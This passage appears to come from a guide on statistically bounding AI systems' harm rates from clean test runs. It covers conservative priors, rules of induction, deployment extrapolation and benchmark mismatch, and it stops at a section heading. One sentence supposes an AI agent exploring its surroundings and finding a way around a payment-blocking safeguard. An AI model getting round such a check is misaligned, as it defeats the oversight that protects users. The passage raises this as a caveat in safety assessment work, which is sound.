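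An assessor who can't justify a weight on zero may still be fairly confident that the rate is below some small bound. Bishop and colleagues were interested in reasoning they had seen during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Experts could not agree that its protection software would fail at most once in 10,000 demands, and the regulators eventually accepted a figure of 1 in 1,000. At one stage the argument seemed to be that people were reasonably confident in the stronger claim, so they could treat the weaker one as certain.

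To test this reasoning, Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% sure that the failure rate is below 5 in 10,000 and states no other belief about it. Before any testing, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is about 105 in 10,000, because the remaining 1% of doubt could all fall on a system that always fails. That chance drops to 5.7 in 10,000 after 50 clean demands and to 5.04 in 10,000 after 1,000.

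The worst case can never fall below 5 in 10,000, because the worst prior puts all of the expert's 99% at exactly that rate. If the expert assigns 90 of those 99 percentage points to a rate of zero, the worst case is 1.2 in 10,000 after 50 clean demands and 0.3 in 10,000 after 1,000. These figures assume that demands are independent and match real operation, and that the judge never misses a failure.

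An assessor can also state the probabilities of several ranges. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) start from the uniform prior but keep only the probabilities it gives to three ranges, with boundaries at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. They then calculate how many independent clean trials are needed for a 99% chance that the next 46 are clean. The uniform prior requires 4,602, but the worst prior with the same three probabilities requires 46,861. That prior puts almost all of its probability on a single rate, about 2.4 in 10,000, which takes far more clean trials to rule out than the higher rates that have most of the probability under the uniform prior.

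Stating more ranges can also help when the test is not clean. A single failure proves that the rate isn't zero, so the weight on zero disappears. If the assessor stated no belief other than P, the worst-case chance of future clean runs then falls to zero, because nothing rules out a system that nearly always fails. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this result on the grounds that engineers would normally withdraw a supposedly perfect system after a failure and look for the fault. With Salako and Muhammad's three ranges, the assessment can continue after one failure, but the required number of trials rises from 46,861 to 52,320.

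### Autonomous vehicles

Self-driving cars are a demanding case because fatal crashes are rare. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Without a prior, showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle is at least as safe takes 275 million miles with no fatality. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state the probability that the vehicle already meets its engineering goal, which they set at 100 times as safe as human drivers. In the worst case, an assessor who states 90% needs 69 million fatality-free miles, and one who states 10% needs 476 million.

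A weak prior belief therefore makes the requirement stricter than using no prior. The calculation also assumes that miles are independent and that neither the vehicle nor the driving conditions change. No number of miles can support a bound below the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

Zhao and colleagues also studied what happens when a new version of a vehicle replaces one that has driven 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs 19 million clean miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied only to the old version. A longer record for the old version can eventually increase the miles the new one needs, since the record could be explained by the old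 version being exceptionally safe and the new one not.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies a similar model to a vehicle that moves to different operating conditions. The assessor is 80% sure that the vehicle met its goal in the old conditions and 90% sure that the new ones are no worse. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, the worst-case confidence in the required bound is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises it to about 89.9%.

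### Doubts about independence

The calculations so far assume that trials are independent, but tests of AI systems often violate this assumption. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derived worst-case bounds that allow for doubt about independence. Their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), shows that when an assessor has such doubt, more clean runs can eventually lower the assessor's confidence.

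In one example, the assessor is 75% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to show that it is at most 1 in 10,000. The worst prior includes a system with a rate just above 1 in 10,000 whose runs all give the same result as the first, so it has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length. A system with independent runs and a rate of 1 in 100,000 becomes less likely to pass as the test gets longer. After enough clean runs, the repeating system is therefore the better explanation of the record.

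A weight on exactly zero prevents this reversal, because a perfect system also passes a test of any length. But Salako and Zhao show that confidence then cannot exceed P/(P + (1 − b) × φ), where b is the required bound and φ is the prior probability that failures tend to cluster. For P = 0.7 and φ = 0.1, the limit is 87.5%. To approach 95%, the assessor would have to start with φ below about 3.7%. For a language model, evidence that the test prompts are varied and independent may therefore be worth more than additional runs.

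### Whether a language model can have a rate of zero

A language model gives every possible next word some probability. If it samples from that full distribution, every harmful text has some chance of appearing, so the harm rate can't be exactly zero. Some sampling methods exclude the least probable words, but a developer would still have to show that this blocks every harmful text on every input. Salako and Zhao make the related point that software for autonomous vehicles can't be expected to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning.

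Supporters of the method can reply that a rate very close to zero would serve almost as well. Strigini and Povyakalo call this "quasi-fault-freeness" and move the probability placed on zero to a small positive rate. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand…*, call a system "quasi-perfect" if it is close enough to perfect for a practical purpose.

How close to zero the lump must be depends on the amount of use. With P = 0.5 and the lump at 1 in a billion, the worst-case chance that the million uses are clean is about 52%. With the lump at 1 in a million, it falls to 19%. For a deployment of a billion uses, even a rate of 1 in a billion would be too high, since it would give a 63% chance of at least one failure.

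The reply keeps the mathematics valid but makes P harder to justify. Bishop and colleagues point out that an expert can believe a program is perfect because it is simple and has formally verified parts. An expert needs a different kind of evidence to believe that a system is too complex to be perfect but has an extremely small failure rate. Bishop and colleagues expect experts to be more comfortable with the first judgment. For a large language model, experts would clearly have to make the second, and the rates involved are too low to establish by testing alone, a limit that Littlewood and Strigini described in 1993.

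### What could support the weight for an AI system

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence for P. A developer could show that earlier products of the same process turned out to be fault-free, or that its checks catch a known, high share of all faults. Neither argument can be conclusive, because nobody can be certain that an earlier product had no faults left.

In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) turn the first argument into a calculation. They treat P as the share of perfect products among all those that a development process could produce. In their example, an assessor starts with a 5% chance that this share is below 90% and a 10% chance that it is below 99%. If ten earlier products each passed 10,000 tests, the chance that the share is below 90% falls from 5% to 2.1% in the worst case.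 With 50 such products it falls to 0.05%, but running a million tests on each of the ten leaves it at 2.1%. If the assessor states only the 5% chance at the start, the earlier products do not lower it in the worst case.

These figures assume that every imperfect product fails once in 1,000 trials, which Zhao and colleagues call unrealistic. If imperfect products fail only once in a million trials, the ten clean records reduce the doubt only from 5% to 4.96%. An AI developer would face this problem if its earlier models had very low failure rates. It would also have few comparable models, and their histories might count against a high P. The small models that Angell and colleagues tested failed on many more questions when asked repeatedly than when asked once. Larger models in ordinary use may do much better, but a developer would need to show that before claiming a high probability of a near-zero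 rate.

P is easier to justify for simple safeguards around a model. Zhao and colleagues note that an autonomous vehicle can have a safety subsystem with a simple job, such as stopping the car, and that engineers may be able to verify it by conventional methods. The equivalent for an AI agent might be a fixed rule that blocks every payment a person hasn't approved. P would then be the probability that the rule works in all circumstances and the agent has no way around it. It would apply only to unauthorized payments, not to other harms such as dangerous advice.

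Zhao and colleagues (2015, 2018) describe a result by Littlewood and Rushby that combines such a safeguard with tests of the model. The chance of harm on a random use is at most the chance that the model attempts the harmful action multiplied by the chance that the safeguard is imperfect. If the model attempts an unauthorized payment in at most 3 of 10,000 uses, and there is a 10% chance that the payment rule has a flaw, the chance of an unauthorized payment is at most 3 in 100,000. If the assessor is 95% sure of each figure, the two 5% doubts add up to 10%, which leaves 90% confidence in the product.

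The calculation is cautious in assuming that a flawed rule fails every time the model attempts a payment. But it also assumes that, once both probabilities are known, the model's attempts are independent of whether the rule has a flaw. That might not hold for an agent that explores its surroundings and attempts more payments after finding a way around the rule.

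## Ask whether any inductive rule can be singled out

Assessors who start from different priors get different probabilities from the same 10,000 clean runs. An inductive rule turns a record of past trials into a probability for the next one, and the disagreement would end if exactly one such rule were correct. Philosophers have looked for that rule since the eighteenth century, when David Hume argued that nothing can prove that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones.

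### The straight rule and its defense

The simplest candidate is the straight rule, which uses the observed frequency as the prediction. If k of n trials were harmful, the rule gives k/n. It therefore gives zero after a single clean run, just as it does after 10,000.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended this rule in the 1930s while accepting Hume's argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes his defense. He took the aim of induction to be finding the limiting frequency, the value that the share of harmful trials would settle on if the trials went on forever. If that value exists, someone who keeps applying the straight rule will eventually get as close to it as they like and stay there, and if it doesn't, no method can find it. He concluded that we lose nothing by using the rule, even though we can't prove it will succeed.

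Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, grants that the observed frequency can still be far from the limit after any number of observations, but doesn't consider this a devastating objection. The possible gap matters a good deal to a developer with a limited test. If the harm rate is 1 in 100,000, the straight rule's estimate will approach that rate in the long run, but about 90% of tests with 10,000 runs will end with an estimate of zero.

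Many other rules also reach the limit. Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, admired Reichenbach's approach but objected that it justifies "too wide a variety of rules". We can add any correction to the observed frequency, and the new rule will reach the same limit as long as the correction shrinks to zero.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the straight rule with one such rival on a series of coin flips. After n flips, the rival adds a correction of (1 − 2f)/n to f, the observed frequency of heads. After one flip that lands heads, the straight rule estimates the frequency as 1 and the rival as 0. After eight flips with three heads, the estimates are 0.375 and 0.406. For a clean test f is zero, so the rival gives 1/n, or 1 in 10,000 in the running example. A rule with a correction of 1,000/n would also converge, but it would give 10%.

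Reichenbach knew about these rivals and preferred the straight rule because it is easier to use. He said himself that this kind of simplicity has no bearing on truth, so it gives a developer no reason to believe that the chance of harm is zero rather than 1 in 10,000.

### Carnap's continuum

In 1952 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap arranged a large family of rules on a single scale. For two outcomes, the probability that the next trial is harmful is:

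(k + λγ)/(n + λ)

Here n is the number of trials so far and k is the number that were harmful. The symbol γ (gamma) is the probability assigned to harm before any trial, and λ (lambda) is the weight of that starting probability, measured in trials. The formula is a weighted average of the observed frequency, k/n, and γ, with weights n and λ.

Setting λ to 0 gives the straight rule, k/n. Setting λ to 2 and γ to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule, (k + 1)/(n + 2). As λ grows without limit, the answer approaches γ whatever happens in the trials. Salmon describes such a limiting rule, which gives each side of a die a probability of 1/6 however often it has come up.

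After a clean test, k is zero and the formula becomes λγ/(n + λ). By choosing λ and γ, an assessor can get almost any answer from the 10,000 clean runs:

| λ | γ | Probability of harm on the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any value | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1/2 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 20 | 1/2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1/2 | 1 in 4 |

Reichenbach's argument gives no reason to prefer one of these rules over another. The difference between Carnap's formula and the observed frequency is λ(γ − k/n)/(n + λ), which shrinks to zero as n grows. Every rule in the table therefore converges to the limiting frequency if there is one.

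### Why choosing a rule means choosing a prior

Carnap's rules ignore the order of the trials. Under Laplace's rule, for example, two clean runs followed by a harmful one have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and a harmful run followed by two clean ones has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. Trials are exchangeable for an assessor who gives every ordering of the same results the same probability.

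The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that if an assessor considers a series exchangeable however far it continues, exactly one prior over the harm rate produces all of the assessor's probabilities. The assessor predicts as if the trials were independent with an unknown rate drawn from that prior, even if they have never thought about a harm rate. For Carnap's formula with λ above zero and γ between 0 and 1, the prior is Beta(λγ, λ(1 − γ)).

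For exchangeable trials, finding the correct rule therefore means finding the correct prior. This is difficult because two beta priors can give estimates that differ by a fixed ratio, however many clean runs there are.

Someone who uses the straight rule as a probability is certain after one clean run that every later run will be clean. By the theorem, the only prior that fits this extreme belief puts all its weight on harm rates of exactly 0 and exactly 1. Any record with both clean and harmful runs refutes that prior, so the straight rule is a way of estimating a frequency and not a sensible set of beliefs about the next trial.

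Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption when the tester draws prompts at random and the system doesn't change during the test. It fails if the prompts get harder or the system retains information from earlier trials. It also fails for individual responses when the tester repeats each prompt ten times in a row, though the prompts can still be exchangeable.

### Giving a universal law a positive probability

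Most of Carnap's rules, like the beta priors they correspond to, give a probability of zero to the law that no trial will ever be harmful. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) reports that most systems of inductive logic have failed to handle such laws satisfactorily. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives the example of ravens. Under a uniform prior, the probability that all ravens are black is close to 1 only after people have seen most of them, yet scientists were confident after seeing a tiny fraction.

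In 1921, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed solving this problem by giving the law itself a positive prior probability. For a clean test, that means giving a positive prior probability to a harm rate of zero.

In the 1960s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka built the same idea into Carnap's system. Hintikka first divided the prior among the possible answers to the question of which outcomes ever occur, then applied a rule like Carnap's within each answer. A new parameter, α, controls how much the assessor doubts universal laws at the start. In a simple version with two outcomes, where the assessor has a uniform prior over the harm rate if both outcomes occur, the probability after n clean runs that harm never occurs is:

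(n + 1)/(n + α + 2)

After 10,000 clean runs, the probability is 99.99% with α = 0, 50% with α = 10,000 and 1% with α = 1,000,000, and it falls toward zero as α grows without limit. Giving laws a positive probability thus solves the problem of the ravens, but the assessor also has to choose α and can't determine the right value from the clean record.

### Solomonoff's universal predictor

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed a more ambitious rule in 1964. It covers every pattern that a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

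A universal computer can run any program. If it is fed random bits as its program, the chance that they match a particular program of length L is 2^(−L). The prior probability of a record is the chance that the computer's output starts with that record. To find the probability of a particular next result, the assessor divides the prior probability of the record with that result added by the prior probability of the record alone.

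Hutter works out what this gives for an unbroken run, such as a clean test. Apart from a constant factor, the predicted chance that the run breaks immediately after n trials is:

2^(−K(n))

K(n), the Kolmogorov complexity of n, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs n. A program that prints "clean" forever can be very short. A program that prints "clean" exactly n times and then "harmful" must also contain a description of n, which takes about K(n) extra bits. Each extra bit halves the program's weight.

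Up to constant factors, 2^(−K(n)) is at most 1/n for most values of n and never much below 1/(n × (log n)²). Ignoring those factors, the chance of a break after a typical number of runs near 10,000 is between roughly 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2 million.

Under Solomonoff's rule, the chances of failure for all values of n add up to a finite total, which leaves a positive probability that the run never breaks. Laplace's chances, 1/(n + 2), add up to infinity, so his rule makes an eventual failure certain. Solomonoff's rule also doesn't assume exchangeability, so someone using it could learn that a system fails on every thousandth trial.

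But the predicted chance jumps when n has a short description. Since 10,000 is 10 to the fourth power, a break after 10,000 runs should be more probable than one after 9,871. Hutter defends such jumps by noting that people expected software failures on January 1, 2000, but this defense doesn't work for a test with randomly ordered prompts, where a prompt's position gives no information about its risk. Hutter adds that the jumps disappear if we don't know where the series started and average over the possibilities.

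### Why nobody can simply use Solomonoff's rule

No program can calculate K(n) for every n. The length of any program that outputs n is an upper limit on K(n), but to show that the program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those may still be running, and there is no general method for telling whether a program will ever stop.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that Solomonoff's predictions are even harder to approximate than K(n). A computer can produce approximations that converge on the right probability, but a later approximation may be worse than an earlier one. Someone who stops the calculation at any point doesn't know how close the answer is.

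This limitation applies to any rule that is meant to learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any rule that a computer can carry out, a procedure can calculate the rule's probabilities at each step and choose an outcome to which the rule gives a probability of at most 50%. The resulting sequence is computable, but the rule never learns to predict it. Against Laplace's rule, the procedure can produce harmful, clean, harmful, clean and so on. A person would soon notice the pattern, but Laplace's rule keeps giving probabilities near 50%.

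The predictions also depend on the choice of universal computer. Changing the computer changes K(n) by at most a constant number of bits for all n, but a difference of just 20 bits changes 2^(−K(n)) by a factor of about a million. Hutter considers the constant reasonably small for natural choices of computer, but accepts that predictions from short records can be arbitrary. The proposed remedy is to lengthen the computer's input by putting all our scientific knowledge before the record. This seems right in principle, though nobody could do it for a safety test.

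Sterkenburg also doubts that it helps much to treat Solomonoff's rule as an ideal to approximate. For any computable rule, we can design a universal computer that makes that rule count as an approximation of Solomonoff's. Trying to approximate the ideal therefore doesn't determine which rule a developer should use after 10,000 clean runs.

### When dividing the trials differently changes the answer

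Laplace's rule needs a count of trials, but some records give only a length of time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022), a report from the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in a region for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%. As the divisions get finer, the answer approaches 50%.

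The two seismologists disagree because a uniform prior means something different for each of them. Before seeing any data, the first gives a quiet decade a 1/2 chance and the second gives it 1/11. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using the limit of ever finer divisions. After a period T with no events, the chance that a further period t has none is:

1/(1 + t/T)

This would suit an AI agent that runs continuously. If it has run for 1,000 hours without a harmful action, the next 1,000 hours have a 50% chance of also being clean, whether the assessor counts in hours or minutes.

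In a long test with separate trials, it hardly matters what we count as one trial. Suppose the 10,000 responses came from 500 conversations, and the million uses are responses in 50,000 similar conversations. Laplace's rule gives a 0.990% chance of a clean deployment if we count responses and 0.992% if we count conversations. The choice matters more when there are few trials. After five clean red-teaming campaigns, the rule gives a 55% chance that the next five are clean if we count each campaign as one trial, but 50% if we count each as 100 separate prompts.

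More than one rule gives answers that don't depend on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil first tried a prior that keeps the same form in any unit, with density proportional to 1 divided by the event rate. Like the Haldane prior, it breaks down after a record with no events, so they added one imaginary event. Adding half an event would also remove the dependence on units, but it would raise the chance of a clean deployment in the running example from 1% to 10%.

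They also warn against using their rule when the forecast covers a much longer period than the record. That warning applies to the running example, where the deployment is 100 times as long as the test.

### Grounds for preferring one rule

Symmetry is a good reason to ignore the order of randomly drawn prompts, but a poor reason to give harmful and clean outputs the same starting probability, because developers train systems to avoid harm. The estimated chance of harm also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If the judge distinguishes 20 kinds of harm and we treat "clean" as one of 21 initially equally likely outcomes, Laplace's rule for several outcomes gives a 20 in 10,021 chance of harm after 10,000 clean runs. This is about 20 times the chance we get with two outcomes, although the outputs are the same.

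We could require a rule to give the same answer however we group the outcomes. Salmon used a related requirement to defend the straight rule in *On Vindicating Induction* (2022), a 1960s paper that the publisher later put online. Hutter shows that, among the standard priors that treat all outcomes alike, only the one corresponding to λ = 0 gives the same answer under every grouping. When every run was clean, that prior again predicts a harm rate of zero, which Hutter calls unacceptably overconfident.

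The arguments for **simplicity** are weak here, despite its intuitive appeal. Reichenbach's version is about convenience, and Solomonoff's depends on the choice of computer. Sterkenburg also shows that we can define the same family of universal predictors without giving shorter programs more weight, so it is unclear whether simplicity explains their success.

**Guaranteed coverage** does single out a number if the assessor wants an upper bound. The Clopper-Pearson bound of 3 in 10,000 is the lowest that a procedure can give after 10,000 clean runs if it must be right at least 95% of the time whatever the harm rate. This requires no prior or theory of induction. But coverage doesn't give a probability of harm on the next trial, and the assessor still has to choose the 95%.

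Domain knowledge can support a lower or higher answer than a general rule gives. Based on 5,000 years of sunrises, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that the sun will not rise tomorrow. Laplace added that someone who understood what causes day and night would be far more confident that it will rise. Norton (2021), in *The Problem of Induction*, traces the problem to logics that rely on universal rules. If that is right, facts about a particular system should justify a prediction better than any general formula can. An assessor who knows how often similar systems failed, or how a safeguard works, has a reason to choose a particular prior, which symmetry can't provide.

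Coverage seems to be the strongest reason for choosing a rule when others must be able to check the bound. Domain knowledge is a better basis for a probability, but developers often disagree about what it implies. They could settle some of these disagreements by checking how well each rule predicted earlier cases.

### Scoring rules on past cases

Critics of Reichenbach raised the case of a reliable fortune-teller, who might predict individual events even in a world without limiting frequencies. Reichenbach replied that the fortune-teller's success rate would itself be a frequency, which the straight rule could find, and he suggested judging methods of prediction by their past success. Briesen describes how the philosopher Gerhard Schurz developed this idea into meta-induction, which takes account of the past success of competing methods.

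This can't answer Hume because, as Salmon points out, using past success to justify induction is circular. A crystal gazer could just as well consult the crystal about whether crystal gazing will work in the future. A developer has a smaller problem, since the people involved already accept that past cases are evidence and disagree only about which rule to use.

The relevant cases are categories of harm that tested clean and that the developer then monitored in use. For each category, the developer would record the numbers of clean runs, monitored uses and harmful outputs found in those uses. Each rule gives a probability that the category stays clean, which the developer can compare with what happened.

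Suppose a developer has 40 such categories, each with 10,000 clean runs followed by 1,000,000 monitored uses, and 16 of the categories stayed clean during the monitored uses. A standard way to score a rule is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the rule gave to the actual result. Losses are added across the categories, and a lower total is better.

| Rule | Predicted chance that a category stays clean | Total log loss over 40 categories |
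|---|---|---|
| Straight rule | 100% | infinite |
| Laplace's rule, Beta(1,1) | 1.0% | 74.1 |
| Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2,1/2) | 10.0% | 39.4 |
| Beta(0.2,1) | 39.7% | 26.9 |

The straight rule has an infinite loss because it assigned zero probability to failures that happened. Beta(0.2,1) does best because its prediction is close to the observed share of 40%. With only 40 categories, that share is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, so values of a from about 0.13 to 0.3 would fit. For a new category with 10,000 clean runs, these values give a chance of harm on the next trial between about 1 in 77,000 and 1 in 33,000, a much narrower range than Carnap's continuum gives.

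Instead of picking one rule, the developer can use a method Sterkenburg describes, which averages the predictions of several rules and increases the weight of those that have done well. The average assigns the actual results at least w times the probability that any one rule assigned them, where w is that rule's starting weight. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that rule's by at most −ln(w). With equal starting weights on the last three rules in the table, the average would have a total loss of at most 28.0, compared with 26.9 for the best rule. This bound holds for any sequence of results, but it covers only the cases already scored, and the best rule so far may not stay the best.

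The record would be misleading if the developer left out categories that caused trouble or chose the rules after seeing the results. Monitoring that misses harmful outputs would make optimistic rules look better than they are. The 40 categories may also amount to fewer than 40 independent cases, because a single flaw in a system can cause several kinds of harm.

A developer without deployment data could start with old test logs. For every category that was clean in the first 1,000 runs of a long test, the developer would check whether it stayed clean in the next 100,000, which keeps the same ratio of 100 to 1. The results would show which rules extrapolate well within a test. Because the test conditions stay the same throughout, the results couldn't show how much the harm rate changes when real users replace the testers.

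## Carry the result from the test to deployment

Suppose for now that users send the same mix of inputs as the test contained, that each use is independent of the others, and that the developer does not change the system. An assessor then needs only the prior and the number of clean runs to calculate the chance that the next m uses will all be clean.

### The chance of a clean deployment

After n clean runs, the chance that the next m uses are all clean is the prior chance of n + m clean trials in a row divided by the prior chance of n. Under the uniform prior, the chance of n clean trials is the average of (1 − p)^n over all rates from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). Dividing 1/(n + m + 1) by 1/(n + 1) gives the formula already used for the uniform prior:

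(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

In the running example, this is about 1%.

The same division works for other priors. Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance of n clean trials is close to 1/√(πn), so the chance of a clean deployment is about (n/(n + m))^(1/2), or 10%. Under a prior that is uniform in log p for p between 1 in a billion and 1, the chance of n clean trials is about (20.15 − ln n)/20.72 when n is far below a billion, and the chance of a clean deployment is 58%. A prior that puts half its weight on a rate of exactly zero and spreads the rest uniformly gives 99.99%.

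| Prior | Next use is clean | Next 10,000 uses are all clean | Next 1,000,000 uses are all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.99% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Jeffreys | 99.995% | 71% | 10% |
| Uniform in log p, from 1 in a billion to 1 | 99.999% | 94% | 58% |
| Half on zero, half uniform | 99.999999% | 99.995% | 99.99% |

Under all four priors, the next use is almost certain to be clean, and the four probabilities differ by at most 0.01 percentage points. But the probability that all million uses are clean ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 1, depending on the prior.

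The gap arises because the two forecasts depend on different parts of the posterior. A single use will probably be clean at any harm rate the test left plausible, but a million uses will probably all be clean only if the rate is below about 1 in a million. The test provides little evidence about rates that low, so the forecast for a million uses depends mostly on how much probability the prior gave them. After the test, the probability that the rate is below 1 in a million is 1% under the uniform prior, 11% under the Jeffreys prior and 63% under the log-uniform prior. These figures are close to the chances of a clean deployment under the same three priors.

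The priors' predictions differ more for longer deployments, because the chance of a clean deployment falls toward zero under every prior except the one that gives some probability to a harm rate of exactly zero. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes a rule the British scientist proposed in 1932 that also gives an endless clean run a positive probability.

An assessor who starts with a uniform prior on the failure rate can't predict far beyond the test. After 10,000 clean runs, the probability that every later use is also clean drops below 95% at about 526 uses.

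### Littlewood and Strigini's limit

Engineers met this problem decades ago in aircraft software, where a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period without failures could contribute to showing that a system met such a requirement. They treated failures as random events with a constant but unknown rate per hour. With a flat prior over that rate, the chance of surviving a further t hours after t₀ clean hours is:

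t₀/(t₀ + t)

This is the time-based version of Laplace's rule that Sevilla and Erdil later recommended. After a clean period, it gives even odds that the next period of the same length will also be clean. An assessor who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and wants a median time to failure of a billion hours therefore needs a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years on one machine. By the same reasoning, an assessor would need about a million clean runs to have even odds that the next million uses will be clean.

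A stronger prior reduces the amount of testing needed, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who wants to believe that the median time to failure is a million hours after seeing only 1,000 clean hours. In one of their examples, the observer starts the test already giving the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours. The 1,000 clean hours raise this only to 50%. They conclude that the observer must already have believed in the system to trust it after the test.

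That conclusion holds if the observer expected the system to pass the test. After a clean test, the chance that test and deployment are both clean equals its prior value divided by the prior chance of passing. Someone who gave the system a 50% chance of surviving the first 1,000 hours and a 25% chance of a million clean hours would raise the second figure to 50%. Developers who already expect their own systems to pass learn little from a clean test. If they were 90% sure of passing, it can raise a 50% chance of a million clean hours only to 56%.

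Finding and fixing failures doesn't avoid the limit either. Littlewood and Strigini analyzed test data from a command and control system whose developers tried to fix the cause of each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining faults are rarer and each further improvement takes more testing.

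*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) looks back on the earlier work and stands by its basic message, although faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible. Longer tests shift the doubt to whether the test equipment and the judge can be trusted. The paper also denies that the earlier work set a fixed numerical limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, on the failure rate anyone could demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

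### How many failures a second series can contain

A developer who can tolerate some failures may want to know how many to expect. The rule of three bounds only the average number of failures in a second series as long as the test, and the actual number can be higher. Tuyl and colleagues therefore recommend taking the limit from the predictive distribution of the number of failures. Under the uniform prior, the chance of exactly k failures is about (1/2)^(k+1), so the 95% limit is 4, which matches their rule of four. The Jeffreys prior gives a limit of 2.

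The uniform prior gives an expected 100 failures in the million uses, but the distribution is lopsided. There is about an even chance of 69 or fewer failures and about a 5% chance of more than 300. A developer who plans staffing or compensation around the expected 100 should be prepared for three times as many.

### When users send different inputs

These forecasts fail if users send different kinds of inputs than the testers did. Littlewood and Strigini warned that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, because a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. They noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

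An assessor can calculate how much a mismatch matters. Suppose input x makes up a share t(x) of the test distribution and a share d(x) of the deployment distribution, and produces a harmful output with probability h(x). The harm rate in testing is the sum of t(x) × h(x) over all inputs, and the rate in use is the sum of d(x) × h(x). If no input is more than w times as common in use as in testing, then d(x) is at most w × t(x) for every x. Each term in the second sum is then at most w times the matching term in the first, so:

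harm rate in use ≤ w × harm rate in testing

If the test gives an upper bound B, the upper bound for deployment is w × B. This holds for both confidence bounds and credible bounds.

Suppose medical questions make up 1% of the test but 20% of real use, and no other input becomes more common by as large a factor. Then w is 20, and the bound rises from 3 to 60 in 10,000, or up to 6,000 failures in the million uses. The test could have missed a problem of that size because only 100 of the 10,000 runs were medical questions, and the rule of three puts the bound for 100 clean runs at 3%. If 3% of the 200,000 medical uses were harmful, there would be 6,000 failures. The tester could have kept the original bound by making medical questions 20% of the test.

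No value of w is large enough to cover inputs that occur in use but could never have occurred in the test. The test can't rule out that they all lead to harm, so the assessor must add their whole share of use, u, and the bound becomes u + w × B. If 1% of uses involve a new tool that the tester never included, and the other inputs match, the bound rises from 3 to 103 in 10,000. Other evidence about the new inputs can reduce the amount added. If it shows that at most 1 in 100 of them leads to harm, the assessor adds only 1 in 10,000.

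In practice, w is hard to find. It has to hold for every input that might fail, so matching the broad categories isn't enough. A test with the right share of medical questions could still contain too few from worried parents, or too few in Spanish.

### How far safety benchmarks are from ordinary use

Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the test to deployment, a clean test puts no upper bound on the harm rate in deployment. All the failures could come from inputs that are very rare in the test and very common in deployment.

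To see how large the mismatch might be, Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from the public LMSYS-Chat-1M collection. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by comparing the words in the prompts and by using a neural network to compare their meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning. Between benchmark prompts and real queries, the averages were 0.057 and 0.055. By other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so combining them would not produce a sample of ordinary use.

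We can't calculate w from these figures, because w is a ratio of frequencies and depends on the worst input. An average similarity could be low even if w were small for the inputs that matter. Real queries also cover so many subjects that their average similarity to one another is probably low, so part of the gap may exist because the benchmarks are narrow.

Kaur also cautions that the comparison covers only ordinary use. A benchmark of harmful requests could differ greatly from everyday queries but resemble what attackers send, as its designers intended. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur says none seems to exist and considers creating one more urgent than building larger benchmarks.

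A test made up entirely of dangerous requests provides no evidence that ordinary requests are harmless, so it isn't necessarily stricter than real use. Suppose dangerous requests make up 1% of use and cause all of the harm. A clean test of 10,000 of them would then put the harm rate in use at no more than 3 in a million. If ordinary requests also lead to harm, the true rate could be higher than that.

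### Tests built from real traffic

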